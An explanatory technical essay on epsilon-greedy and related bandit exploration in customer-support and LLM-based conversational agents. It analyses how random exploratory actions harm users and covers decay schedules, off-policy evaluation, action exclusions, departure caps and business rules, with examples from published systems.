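# Epsilon-greedy exploration in live conversational agents: can the harm to users be bounded?

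## Epsilon-greedy exploration and what counts as an action in a conversation

Epsilon-greedy exploration is a rule for choosing actions in a system that learns from the results of its choices. The system usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but with a small probability, ε (epsilon), it picks an action at random to learn how well that action works. In a conversational agent such as a customer-support chatbot, this means a user who came for help may get a worse answer so that later users get better ones. How much harm this can do depends first of all on which actions the agent can choose from.

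### Learning from one answer at a time

An online shop's support agent might have five possible responses to "my parcel has not arrived": send a tracking link, ask for the order number, explain the delivery times, offer a replacement, or transfer the customer to a human. The customer can then click yes or no to "Did this help?", which the agent records as a 1 or a 0. The agent has no record of what the same customer would have clicked after any of the other four responses.

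This is a contextual bandit problem. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) describes a learner that observes a context, chooses one of K actions, and observes the result of that action only. Here the context is the customer's message and whatever else the agent knows about the order, and K is 5. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each context. The reward is the recorded 1 or 0. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action or, in practice, with following the best policy the designers allow for.

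Regret measures only the outcomes that the system records. If a customer clicks yes and then waits a week for a parcel that the courier has lost, the agent records a success even though the customer was harmed.

Now suppose that the handover would satisfy 70% of these customers and the tracking link 60%, but the agent has tried the handover twice and failed both times. Its estimate for the handover is therefore 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action) will send the tracking link from then on, so it will never get the data to correct that estimate. On average, it will satisfy 1,000 fewer customers over 10,000 conversations than if it had always handed them over, and this loss won't be visible in its records. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for building exploration into an agent that chooses tools.

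A purely greedy learner can fall into this trap, but it doesn't always. Bietti and colleagues turned more than 500 classification datasets into simulated bandit problems by hiding the result of every action except the chosen one, and a purely greedy learner came a close second among the methods they compared. They suggest this is probably because contexts vary, so different actions look best for different customers and the learner ends up trying most of them. They also warn that greedy learning can fail arbitrarily badly where deliberate exploration matters. A support agent that gets the same complaint thousands of times a week has less of this variation to rely on.

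### The rule and its relatives

At each decision, an epsilon-greedy agent draws uniformly from all K actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the greedy action. The uniform draw can land on the greedy action too, so the probabilities are:

- greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/K
- every other action: ε/K

With K = 5 and ε = 0.1, the shop's agent sends the tracking link with probability 0.92 and makes each other response, including the handover, with probability 0.02. While the link stays the greedy action, ten thousand conversations would yield about 200 handovers, enough to estimate the handover's success rate with a standard error of about 0.03. The agent would probably have switched its greedy action well before then. The responses with probability 0.02 are exploratory actions, which the agent takes to learn and not because they look good. Some writers call them off-policy actions, since the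 greedy policy would not have chosen them.

An agent with a fixed ε never stops exploring. After a million conversations it still explains delivery times to one customer in fifty, even if that response has clearly failed. The usual remedy is to let ε decay. If ε at the t-th decision is 100/t, capped at 1, the agent makes about 560 random draws in its first 10,000 decisions and only about 230 in the next 90,000. But the decay schedule has to be tuned, and once ε is close to zero, the agent is slow to detect changes such as the courier's tracking page no longer working. Another option is for the agent to try every action a set number of times at the start and then turn greedy, which concentrates the random responses on the first customers.

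Softmax exploration, or Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is a "temperature". Take three actions with estimates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1 the agent picks them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time, whereas epsilon-greedy would pick the second and third equally often. Softmax avoids actions that look bad, but it ignores how much evidence each estimate is based on, so the agent would almost never choose the unlucky handover.

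Thompson sampling takes into account how much evidence the agent has about each action. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one value per action from those distributions, and takes the action with the highest draw. After two failures in two tries, starting from a uniform prior, the chance that the handover's true success rate exceeds 0.6 is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the tracking link is known to succeed 60% of the time and no other response competes, the agent hands over 6.4% of customers, three times as many as under epsilon-greedy. After 200 failures it would hand over almost nobody. Upper-confidence-bound methods also use uncertainty, but without random draws. They add a bonus to each action's estimate, which is larger when there is little evidence, and choose the action with the highest total. LinUCB, which computes both the estimate and the bonus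 with a linear model of the context, appears very often in recent work on language models.

On performance alone, epsilon-greedy does poorly. Bietti and colleagues compared methods on 330 held-out datasets, counting only statistically significant wins and losses. Under the reward coding they generally preferred, epsilon-greedy lost to the plain greedy learner on 54 more datasets than it won, and to an approximate form of Thompson sampling on 17 more. A variant that draws at random only from actions that could plausibly be the best often improved on the basic rule, but other methods frequently beat the variant too.

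Epsilon-greedy gives every action a known, positive probability, so its logs are well suited to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under an old one. The standard estimator divides each recorded result by the probability of the action taken, so a yes after a handover made with probability 0.02 counts as 50. These estimates are noisy when probabilities are small and impossible when a probability is zero. Bietti and colleagues note that logs from methods that choose deterministically are unfit for off-policy evaluation.

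### Why a language model's temperature is something else

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, the software divides the scores by a temperature and converts them to probabilities, and a random draw picks one. This is the softmax formula again, but an ordinary chatbot running at a normal temperature is not exploring, because its scores do not estimate the shop's reward and it does not change when a customer clicks no.

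Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play two-option bandit games at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. When both options paid out 25% of the time, the models at temperature 0 still picked one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. Higher temperatures mostly changed the surface pattern of choices, while the fitted strategy remained slow learning with almost deterministic choice. The clearest exception was Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2, in a game where one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. It chose the better option in 65% of trials, down from 98%, and its winnings fell from about 74 to 50, because the higher temperature added noise that did not help the model learn. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*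 (2025) also reports no systematic shift in exploration strategy when only the temperature changed, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes short-sighted greedy play as a tendency of most language models. Newer models may play these games better, but the temperature would still act on the same scores.

Two results seem to point the other way. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a language model carries out the sampling step of a Thompson-style method, and its temperature strongly affected exploration. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) reports that a decaying temperature beat every fixed one, because a high fixed temperature kept the method from settling on a choice later and a low one made it explore too little at the start. In both papers, the model is part of an algorithm that tracks rewards and feeds them back, so temperature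 can drive exploration when the system around the model is learning.

### What the agent draws from

The epsilon-greedy formula needs a list of K actions, and a conversation offers several very different lists.

The smallest unit that could count as an action is a single token. With ε = 0.01 per token, a 200-token reply has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no random draws. Nearly nine in ten replies would therefore contain at least one uniform draw from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Most such draws produce nonsense, but the worse ones produce plausible errors, such as a wrong digit in a refund amount. The feedback is also too sparse to show which choices helped, because one click covers 200 of them and each affects all the later ones. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists work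 that treats single tokens as bandit actions, and identifies this dependence between tokens as the problem such work has to handle.

Whole replies are also hard to use as actions, because nobody can list every possible reply and a uniform draw over all texts would produce gibberish. A system can instead have the model write, say, four candidates and pick one at random. This choice is well defined, but the candidates are new each time, so no human has read them in advance, and a click on one provides little evidence about the next batch unless some model generalises between them.

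Vetted replies, like the shop's five, fit the rule much better. Staff can check each one, the same replies recur often enough for clicks to accumulate, and the probabilities are exact. Choosing which language model answers has the same advantages, though what needs vetting is different. A randomly chosen model still writes its own best attempt, so the user risks getting a weak model's answer rather than random text. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) can also be chosen from a short list. Its effect lasts as long as the prompt stays in place, so it makes sense to draw once per conversation rather than at every turn.

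Randomising tool calls needs more care. An agent's list of actions may include both looking up an order and issuing a refund, and a uniform draw is equally likely to pick either. Clarifying questions are usually among the least harmful actions to randomise, since an unnecessary one adds only a turn to the customer's conversation.

Actions that are harmless one at a time can still fail the user if their order matters. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent trained to book cinema tickets by choosing at each turn from 39 harmless dialogue acts, such as greeting the user, asking for the date, confirming or closing. The agent earned 40 points for a booking and lost 10 for a failure and 1 for every turn. A learner that explored at random did not complete one booking in thousands of simulated conversations, because a random sequence of acts almost never leads to one.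 Every method, including Thompson sampling, failed until the researchers seeded the agent's memory with 100 example dialogues from a crude rule-based agent that succeeded 18% of the time. After that, the best Thompson-based agent reached about 50% success in simulation, against 27% for epsilon-greedy.

Epsilon-greedy suits choices from a short, stable list where every item would be acceptable to this customer at this point in the conversation, and where the reward arrives soon enough to be attributed to the choice that produced it. Vetted replies, models, prompts, clarifying questions and some tools can meet these conditions, but tokens and free text cannot.

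### Bandits around language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly uses the same levels. Chen and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found bandit methods used to choose prompts, tools, retrieved documents, models and decoding settings. Several of the newest systems choose which model should answer a request, a task known as routing. A strong model costs more per request than a weak one and is often unnecessary.

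*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) routes queries between ten models with LinUCB and compares several exploration rules on a public benchmark of 8,400 queries. Each router in the comparison learned from scratch and saw only the chosen model's reward. LinUCB alone scored 69.8, Thompson sampling 70.0, and LinUCB with either epsilon-greedy draws or a forced warm-up phase 70.7. Sending every query to one cheap model scored 70.3. The gaps are small and each rule had only three runs, but adding random draws did not lower LinUCB's score in this comparison. The version that the company submitted scored 72.1. It had started from a set of prompts on which every model's result was already known, so this initial learning exposed no users to exploration. In deployment, the router can keep learning, which the company says may add "exploration variance", or run frozen with exploration off, as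 the submitted version did.

Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025) study a setting closer to a conversation in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*. Their router picks a model, learns whether the user is satisfied, and if not picks again, up to four times. The method, "Greedy LinUCB", explores, and is greedy only in the sense that it never plans beyond the current turn. Its average accuracy, counting all attempts, was 72%, against 64% for the best earlier router. It was right on the first attempt 48% of the time, so a real user would have read a wrong answer first in about half of all cases. A variant that puts strong models first was right on the first attempt 71% of the time.

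Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, reduce the need for exploration by predicting how the models the router did not call would have performed. Their analysis still assumes that every model keeps a minimum probability of selection. They say a router can ensure this by sometimes choosing a model uniformly at random, which is what epsilon-greedy does.

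In OLIVIA, a frozen language model reasons about the task, and a small LinUCB layer on top chooses the tool for the agent's next step. Yu and colleagues rejected epsilon-greedy because it ignores the context when it explores, and Thompson sampling because its randomness can be harder to diagnose in deployment. With a small open model, the F1 score (a measure of how well the chosen tools match the right ones) rose from 0.27 to 0.37 on one of four tool-use benchmarks and by less on the others.

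None of these four systems learned from live users. Poon and colleagues' "satisfied user" was a benchmark's answer key, which another language model applied on three of the four datasets, and OLIVIA's reward came from a list of correct tools, neither of which a deployed agent has. Lipton and colleagues tested their agents in 398 dialogues with people recruited from their own organisations, but only after exploration had ended. Microsoft's Virtual Agent and Amazon's Alexa have explored on the public, and the code editor Cursor trains a model on its users' live responses.

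### Learning from ordinary conversations

Another approach adds no random actions and learns from what users say next. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% of user messages repeated an earlier request with some feedback on the previous reply. In one of their methods, a model uses this feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. Another method generates 64 new replies to an old request, and a reward model selects the best and worst using a summary of that user's preferences. The original users never see the rewrites or the new replies.

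*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't use a reward model. The method shows the language model its earlier reply together with the user's follow-up, identifies which tokens in the reply become less likely, and trains the model to produce them less often. After training on 14,000 conversations, one model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model gained eight points on that test, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The tests of adaptation to individual tastes used simulated users.

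This spares users the exploratory reply, but the agent never observes how they would have reacted to the alternative. In the shop, the agent can learn from "I already tried that link" that the link failed, but not how many customers a handover would satisfy, so it has to rely on a model's guess. Many customers also give no feedback. Only 1.25% of the WildChat messages expressed approval, and someone who gives up leaves no message to learn from. Old logs contain some accidental variety, but they usually lack the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs. Kleine Buening and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities of the GPT models that wrote the WildChat replies, so they used a training objective that they acknowledge is biased.

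## What random actions cost: the average, the conversation and the whole user base

A random draw costs the user the difference between the greedy action and whatever the agent drew instead. Write μ(a) for the true mean reward of action a, and g for the greedy action. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes g and loses nothing relative to it. With probability ε it draws from all K actions, and its expected reward is then the plain average of the K means. So the expected loss per decision is

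ε × [μ(g) − average of μ(a) over all K actions]

or ε times the average gap between the greedy action and a uniformly drawn one. Some of the gaps can be negative. When the shop's agent wrongly preferred the tracking link, a random handover was a gain for the customer who got it.

Regret has a second part, μ(best) − μ(g), which is the loss from favouring g when another action is better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) similarly splits regret between the greedy choices and the uniform ones. Exploration increases the random part now to reduce the greedy part later. If ε is fixed, the random part never shrinks, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

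### Ten million decisions a day

Suppose an agent holds a million conversations a day, each with ten turns. At every turn it chooses among 20 candidate replies with ε = 0.01, and the user can click yes or no. The greedy reply gets a yes 70% of the time, eighteen others get one 60% of the time, and the last gets one 10% of the time. This last reply is dangerous. For example, it might tell someone with a swelling battery to keep charging it.

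The gap is 0 for the greedy reply, 0.1 for each of the eighteen and 0.6 for the dangerous one, for an average of 0.12. With exploration on 1% of decisions, the expected loss is 0.0012 per decision, which lowers the success rate from 70% to 69.88%. A product team would struggle to see that drop on a dashboard, but it means 12,000 fewer yeses a day and about 4.4 million fewer a year.

On the same day, one in twenty of the 100,000 random draws selects the dangerous reply, resulting in 5,000 dangerous actions. These account for only a quarter of the lost yeses. If the dangerous advice sounded confident and users clicked yes 70% of the time, the same 5,000 actions would add nothing to regret.

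With ε at 0.01, a ten-turn conversation has a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) of containing no random draws. About 9.6% of conversations, some 96,000 a day, contain at least one. To keep that share to 1%, the designers would have to set ε at about 0.001 per turn. The calculation also treats turns as separate, but a bad reply at turn two can spoil the eight that follow, and a bandit that scores each turn on its own will not count that damage.

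A single user's exposure accumulates. Someone who has one conversation a week has a 23% chance of receiving the dangerous reply within a year, and someone who has one every day has an 84% chance. Better answers to other people do not make up for the harm to that user, especially if it is permanent. An average hides such harm, so some methods limit tail risk instead. These figures assume that the dangerous reply is on the list at every turn. If it is dangerous in only one situation in a hundred, the daily count falls to 50, which is still high.

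### Letting ε shrink

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give a precise schedule for the decay. At the n-th decision their agent explores with probability

ε = cK/(d²n), capped at 1

where c is a tuning constant and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best action and the second best. They prove that, for c above 5, the probability of choosing any particular inferior action at decision n is at most about c/(d²n) once n is large. The sum of 1/n grows like the logarithm of the number of decisions, and so does the regret. Going from one million decisions to two million then adds about as much regret as going from two million to four.

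In the running example the gap is 0.1. With d = 0.1 and c = 6, the first 12,000 decisions are entirely random. At this traffic they take less than two minutes and include about 600 dangerous actions. By the end of the first day the agent has made about 93,000 random draws, only slightly fewer than with the fixed rate. The large reduction comes later. After a year the agent makes about 33 random draws a day, of which one or two are dangerous.

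But to work out d, the designers would need to know the success rates of the two best replies. Suppose one of the eighteen ordinary replies actually succeeds 72% of the time. The gap between best and second best is now 0.02, so d = 0.1 breaks the theorem's condition and the agent may stop exploring before it finds the better reply. Setting d = 0.02 restores the guarantee, but the random phase grows 25-fold, to 300,000 decisions. The theorem also doesn't cover contextual problems, in which the gap differs from one situation to another.

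*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule that does not use the gap. It sets ε at decision t to (K log t / t)^(1/3), and regret then grows roughly as t^(2/3), slower than linear but much faster than logarithmic. If the formula is applied as written, with natural logarithms, ε is still 3.2% at the end of the first day and takes about 40 days to fall below 1%.

The table counts random draws only, and leaves out any dangerous replies that an agent takes because its early estimates are wrong.

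| Rule | Random draws, day 1 | Dangerous actions, day 1 | Dangerous actions, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, fixed | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,825,000 |
| ε = 0.001, fixed | 10,000 | 500 | 182,500 |
| Auer and colleagues, d = 0.1 | 93,000 | 4,600 | 8,200 |
| Auer and colleagues, d = 0.02 | 1,350,000 | 68,000 | 156,000 |
| Schedule without the gap | 460,000 | 23,000 | 1,320,000 |

No decay schedule for ε eliminates the loss from random actions. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that, in epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε, the exploration steps alone cause a loss at least on the order of log T over T decisions when ε falls like 1/t, and a larger loss when ε falls more slowly.

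Auer and colleagues also simulated seven problems with two or ten actions, running each for 100,000 plays and averaging over 100 runs. They set d to the true gap and searched for a good c for each problem separately. With this tuning, the decaying rule was almost always the best of the methods they compared. One exception was a problem with ten actions whose success rates ran from 0.9 down to 0.6, where uniform draws chose the worst actions as often as the runners-up. No single c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance degraded rapidly when c was badly chosen.

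Some experimenters doubt that decay is worthwhile. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) tests only fixed rates because an earlier study by Vermorel and Mohri found no practical advantage in decreasing them. Both views could be right, since a short experiment could easily miss the benefit. In the table, the fixed rate and the well-tuned schedule produce about the same number of random draws over the first day, but differ by a factor of more than 200 over a year.

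Decaying ε also relies on the best reply staying the best. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that a fixed ε can also fail when the best action changes. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second. The agent averages over its whole history, so an action with 1,000 recorded zeros needs 1,000 ones before its average reaches 0.5. With a larger ε, the agent collects ones faster after the change, but it has also collected more zeros before it. They prove that, for every fixed ε, the worst-case loss with a single change is at least an eighth of a reward unit per decision. An agent can avoid this particular problem by discarding old data, but then it has to keep relearning what it discarded, which exposes more users to bad replies.

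### What a tenfold cut buys

Lowering ε is the simplest way to reduce the 5,000 dangerous actions a day. At ε = 0.001 there are 500, about 1% of conversations contain a random draw, and the agent loses 1,200 yeses a day to exploration instead of 12,000.

If the reply that succeeds 72% of the time is available again, the agent needs about 2,000 tries to estimate its success rate with a standard error of 0.01, half the difference it has to detect. At ε = 0.01, each reply gets 5,000 random tries a day, so this takes about ten hours. At ε = 0.001, it takes four days. Until the agent switches, it loses an average of 0.02 yeses per decision, or 200,000 a day over ten million decisions. With ε = 0.001, it therefore loses roughly 730,000 more yeses before switching than with ε = 0.01. It loses fewer yeses to random replies, but takes about two months to make up the difference.

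Cutting epsilon looks like a mistake when measured by reward, at least if there is a better reply to find. It looks like an improvement when measured by dangerous actions, but a smaller one than the daily figures suggest. Under uniform draws, the agent tries the dangerous reply on average once for every random try of the promising one, whatever the value of epsilon. Both agents therefore take about 2,000 dangerous actions to learn what they need, the fast one in ten hours and the slow one in four days. The real reduction in dangerous actions begins once the agent has learned enough but keeps drawing at random.

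A smaller service has less room to lower ε. With 1,000 conversations a day and ε = 0.01, each reply gets five random tries a day, so reaching 2,000 tries takes more than a year. At ε = 0.001 it takes eleven years, and the product will probably have changed by then.

Setting ε to 0 removes the harm from random actions, but the agent can get stuck on a worse action, as the shop's agent did. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) splits a greedy agent's regret into a one-off loss from learning and a loss from settling on a worse action, which grows with the number of decisions.

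### Why uniform draws teach so little

After 100 tries, the agent's estimate for the dangerous reply is about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This is 20 standard errors below its estimate for the greedy reply. At ε = 0.01, the agent reaches this point in half an hour. It then sends the dangerous reply about 4,900 more times on the first day and continues on the following days, but these tries only refine an estimate that is already too low to change its choice.

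*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* says a "big flaw" of epsilon-greedy is that its exploration does not depend on the rewards observed so far. A classical result by Lai and Robbins, restated by Auer and colleagues, can be used to estimate roughly how much exploration is wasted. In the long run, any good method must try each inferior action at least (ln n)/D times in n decisions, where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily that action can be distinguished from the best one by its rewards. Some methods come close to this minimum. For ten million decisions, the formula gives about 710 tries for a reply that succeeds 60% of the time. It gives only about 20 for the dangerous reply, because its 10% success rate is easy to distinguish from the best reply's 70%. Uniform exploration tries each of these two replies 5,000 times.

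Some of the 20 tries may still harm someone. The bound measures how much evidence the agent needs if it learns only from rewards. It needs none of that evidence if its designers have already removed the reply from its options.

Uniform draws also leave a log that suits off-policy evaluation. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) reports that such a log was worth little for the Microsoft Virtual Agent, a customer-support system. Its measure is the effective sample size, roughly the number of full-information examples the log is equivalent to. Each logged decision gets a weight w, the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw².

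Take 20 actions and ε = 0.1. The old policy takes its greedy action with probability 0.905 and each other action with probability 0.005. The new policy always picks one definite action, which matches the old greedy action in half of all situations. There are three possible weights:

- 1/0.905, about 1.1, where the policies agree and the log holds the greedy action
- 1/0.005, or 200, where they disagree and a random draw happened to produce the new policy's choice
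- 0 for every other logged decision

The average squared weight is 0.5 × 1/0.905 + 0.5 × 1/0.005, or about 100.6. Because the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is n divided by this number, or about 0.01n, so a hundred logged decisions count as about one. Karampatziakis and colleagues report the same figure for a new policy that "otherwise acts randomly". The figure holds if this means that the policy makes a fixed, arbitrary choice in each situation. If the policy instead drew at random in half of its decisions, it would resemble the old one more closely, and the effective sample size would be about 0.37n.

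At ε = 0.01, the weight of 200 rises to 2,000, and the effective sample from the running example's ten million decisions falls to about 10,000. At ε = 0.001, it falls to about 1,000. Of the 100,000 random draws made each day at ε = 0.01, only about 2,500 show what the new policy would have done differently. The other 97,500 may help to evaluate other policies, which is useful because designers often don't know in advance which ones they will want to compare. But they rarely want to evaluate a policy that gives dangerous advice. Microsoft's team eventually replaced the uniform draws with draws weighted towards plausible candidates.

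A large effective sample also doesn't prove that a policy is safe. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticizes the formula for using only the weights and ignoring the quantity being estimated. In one example, the two distributions are identical, so every weight is 1 and the formula returns the full sample, yet the relative error grows without limit as the event of interest gets rarer. If a harm happens once in a million decisions, an effective sample of 10,000 would usually contain no cases, and even ten million fully informative decisions would contain only about ten, give or take three.

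### Choosing the rate by optimisation

Designers can compute ε. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) gives a method for recommendation systems that serve their users in successive periods, with a separate exploration rate for each period. The method expresses Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret under prior beliefs about how good the items are, as a function of all the rates. The exact function is hard to work with, so the method minimises a smooth approximation of it. In simulations that included MovieLens and Netflix data, the optimised rates outperformed existing rules of thumb across a wide variety of settings.

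This method addresses some of the trade-offs above. A random draw can improve only the periods that follow it, so a draw in the last period improves nothing and a fixed exploration rate is rarely right. The method requires a prior but not the exact gap, and its reward models so far are linear. It does not yet cover preferences that change over time or additional constraints.

The objective includes only reward. In the running example, a dangerous action loses 0.6 of a yes and an ordinary inferior reply loses 0.1, so the optimiser would choose one dangerous action over seven inferior replies. If a better reply exists, 200,000 yeses a day are at stake, so the optimiser would probably favour more exploration at the start. The simulations also did not test the chosen rates on live users.

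### Letting experts bear the cost

Riou, Jabaian and colleagues (2021), in *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning*, worked with real users and aimed to control the burden that online learning places on them. In conversations of about a minute, the user and a French-language system tried to work out the message of a picture of a fruit. The system had to learn to interpret what the user said and to choose its next dialogue act, such as confirming a detail or offering an explanation.

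In two of the three learning versions, a bandit decided after each user turn whether to learn nothing, ask the user to confirm the system's interpretation, or ask for a full correction. Each question counted as user effort, which the bandit's loss function weighted equally with the system's improvement. Users could also score individual replies, so the system could get feedback on bad replies before the conversation ended.

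Experts who knew the system and the task did the training. Thirteen other people, mostly novices, then tested the results without knowing which version they had.

| Version | Training dialogues | Test dialogues | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No online learning | 0 | 142 | 29% |
| Learns interpretation only | 80 | 96 | 70% |
| Learns both tasks separately | 140 | 96 | 89% |
| Learns both tasks in one policy | 140 | 96 | 65% |

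The best version needed only 140 training dialogues, whereas Lipton and colleagues' booking agent, which explored at random, had failed through thousands of simulated ones. The systems and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but frequent feedback from a cooperative expert is plausibly part of why the best version learned so quickly. The experts also began with simple dialogues and moved on to harder ones once the system could handle them.

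Riou and colleagues controlled the work of answering questions and correcting the system. Their dialogue acts were harmless, and a bad choice wasted at most a minute or so of a volunteer's time. A riskier agent could still follow the same order, in which experts talk to the untrained system and the public talks to the trained one. In the running example, staff would find out that the dangerous reply fails if they tried it 100 times in test conversations and reacted as real customers do. They would need about 2,000 tries of each reply to tell a 72% reply from a 70% one.

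## Limiting which actions are randomised, and how often

The dangerous reply in the running example reaches 5,000 users a day because it is on the list the agent draws from. Designers can remove it from the list or limit how far a new policy can move from the old one. A system that does one of these may give users none of the protection of the other.

Excluding an action sets its probability to zero, either everywhere or in certain situations. If the dangerous reply is excluded, the agent spreads its 100,000 daily random draws over the other 19 replies, takes no dangerous actions and loses about 9,500 yeses a day instead of 12,000. But somebody has to know that the reply is dangerous. The agent also collects no data on an excluded action, so its data can't show that the exclusion was a mistake.

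A departure cap puts no action off limits. It requires the new policy to keep behaving like the old one most of the time. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, measure this with a replication rate. For a given situation it is

R = 1 − ½ × Σ |new(a) − old(a)|

where new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. R is 1 if the policies are identical and 0 if they have no action in common.

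Suppose the old policy always sends the greedy reply and the new one explores with ε = 0.01. The greedy reply's probability falls by 0.0095 and that of each of the other 19 replies rises by 0.0005, so R is 0.9905. The new policy satisfies a 99% cap but still sends the dangerous reply 5,000 times a day. A policy that sent the dangerous reply in 1% of all decisions would also satisfy the cap, and would send it 100,000 times a day.

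The cap also restricts changes unrelated to random draws. When the shop's agent learns that the handover works better than the tracking link, it should swap their probabilities of 0.92 and 0.02. The swap would satisfy more customers, but its replication rate is only 0.1. If a 99% cap compares each policy with the one just before it, the agent can move one percentage point per update and needs 90 updates to finish, which takes three months at one update a day. If the cap compares every policy with the original, the agent can never finish. A harmful change would be just as slow, which gives staff time to notice it.

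### Two sensible options at a time

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) relied on exclusions alone. Their system, NJFun, was a telephone service that helped callers find something to do in New Jersey. It had to get the activity, location and time of day from each caller. The researchers described each point in a conversation with seven features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and the number of times the system had already asked. This gave 62 possible states.

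In 20 of these states, the designers fixed the action. In the other 42 they allowed two actions, because they thought both were reasonable and experts disagreed about which was better. For example, the system could open with "How may I help you?" or ask for an activity by name, and it could confirm what it had heard or move on. The designers worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller. During training, the system chose between the two actions with equal probability every time, which is epsilon-greedy with ε = 1 and K = 2.

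Fifty-four AT&T employees from outside the project made 311 complete training calls. They were told in the instructions that the system might change its behaviour, even within a call. Each caller had six set tasks, such as finding a museum for a rainy afternoon. The researchers used these calls to estimate which of the 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) possible policies was best, and 21 other employees then tested that policy in 124 calls.

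Callers completed 52% of tasks in training and 64% in testing, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). A looser measure, which gave credit for partly correct requests, improved significantly. The gain came from the later tasks, when callers had some practice. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks and fell, though not significantly, from 66% to 55% on the first two. Callers' own ratings did not change significantly.

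NJFun completed half of its calls while choosing at random wherever it was allowed more than one action, whereas Lipton and colleagues' booking agent completed none when it explored at random. The tasks differ, but much of the gap is probably explained by the actions NJFun was not allowed to take, such as saying goodbye before it had found anything.

If the learned policy had worked equally well for the training callers, about 35 more of their 311 calls would have succeeded. But that policy did not exist at the start, when the alternative to randomising was a designer's guess. Singh and colleagues estimated how five standard designs would have performed by selecting the training calls in which the random choices matched each design. Four had completion rates of 20% to 46%, below the 52% for random choices, and one reached 64%. These estimates are rough, because each used only 5 to 15 calls,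 and the same method overestimated the learned policy's completion rate, giving 83% when it achieved 64%. Still, they give some reason to think that randomising among vetted options left callers little worse off than choosing one option by intuition would have.

A failed call wasted a few minutes of an employee's time. The designers also had only 42 pairs of prompts to check.

### Rules first, then the draw

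The Microsoft Virtual Agent served real customers, and its list of candidates changed with every message. In the application that Karampatziakis and colleagues describe in most detail, the agent chose how to respond to a customer's description of a problem. It could show a solution or start a troubleshooting dialogue, ask a yes/no question, offer two to four possible meanings to choose from, or say that it hadn't understood.

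The system handled each request in this order:

1. Retrieval components, such as a search engine, collected potential actions.
2. Business rules struck out forbidden actions and left the legal ones.
3. The policy scored the legal actions and gave each a probability.
4. The sampling code drew one action.
5. The system logged the context, the potential and legal actions, the chosen action and its probability, and the versions of the rules and the policy. It then responded to the customer.

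One business rule required the system to comply when a customer asked for a human agent. This leaves only one legal action, so K = 1 and no value of ε can change the outcome. A departure cap could not guarantee this, because even a 99.9% cap would allow the system to refuse one request in a thousand.

The rule depends on software recognising the request, and a customer who types "is anyone actually there?" may not trigger it. Applying the rule generously would catch more of these requests. An unnecessary offer of a human does the customer little harm, but the company has to pay for the call centre.

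An earlier version of the system had many more rules around the learning module. They sometimes kept it from running or overrode its decision afterwards, which made it hard to work out how likely the system had been to show the customer what they saw. When the team reviewed these rules, most turned out to be developers' assumptions, such as a preference for multi-step dialogues over support articles. The team kept only the important ones as business rules. The others could go into the policy as starting behaviour, which the agent could revise as data came in. This reduced the main drawback of exclusions, which is that the agent can't learn about excluded actions.

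Logging the forbidden candidates also helps the team revise the rules. If a new rule removes actions, off-policy evaluation can estimate the effect from old logs. If it permits new actions, the logs contain no results for them, so the team can only find the situations where those actions would appear and ask people to judge the risk. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest giving newly permitted actions a low maximum probability until the next model has trained on some examples.

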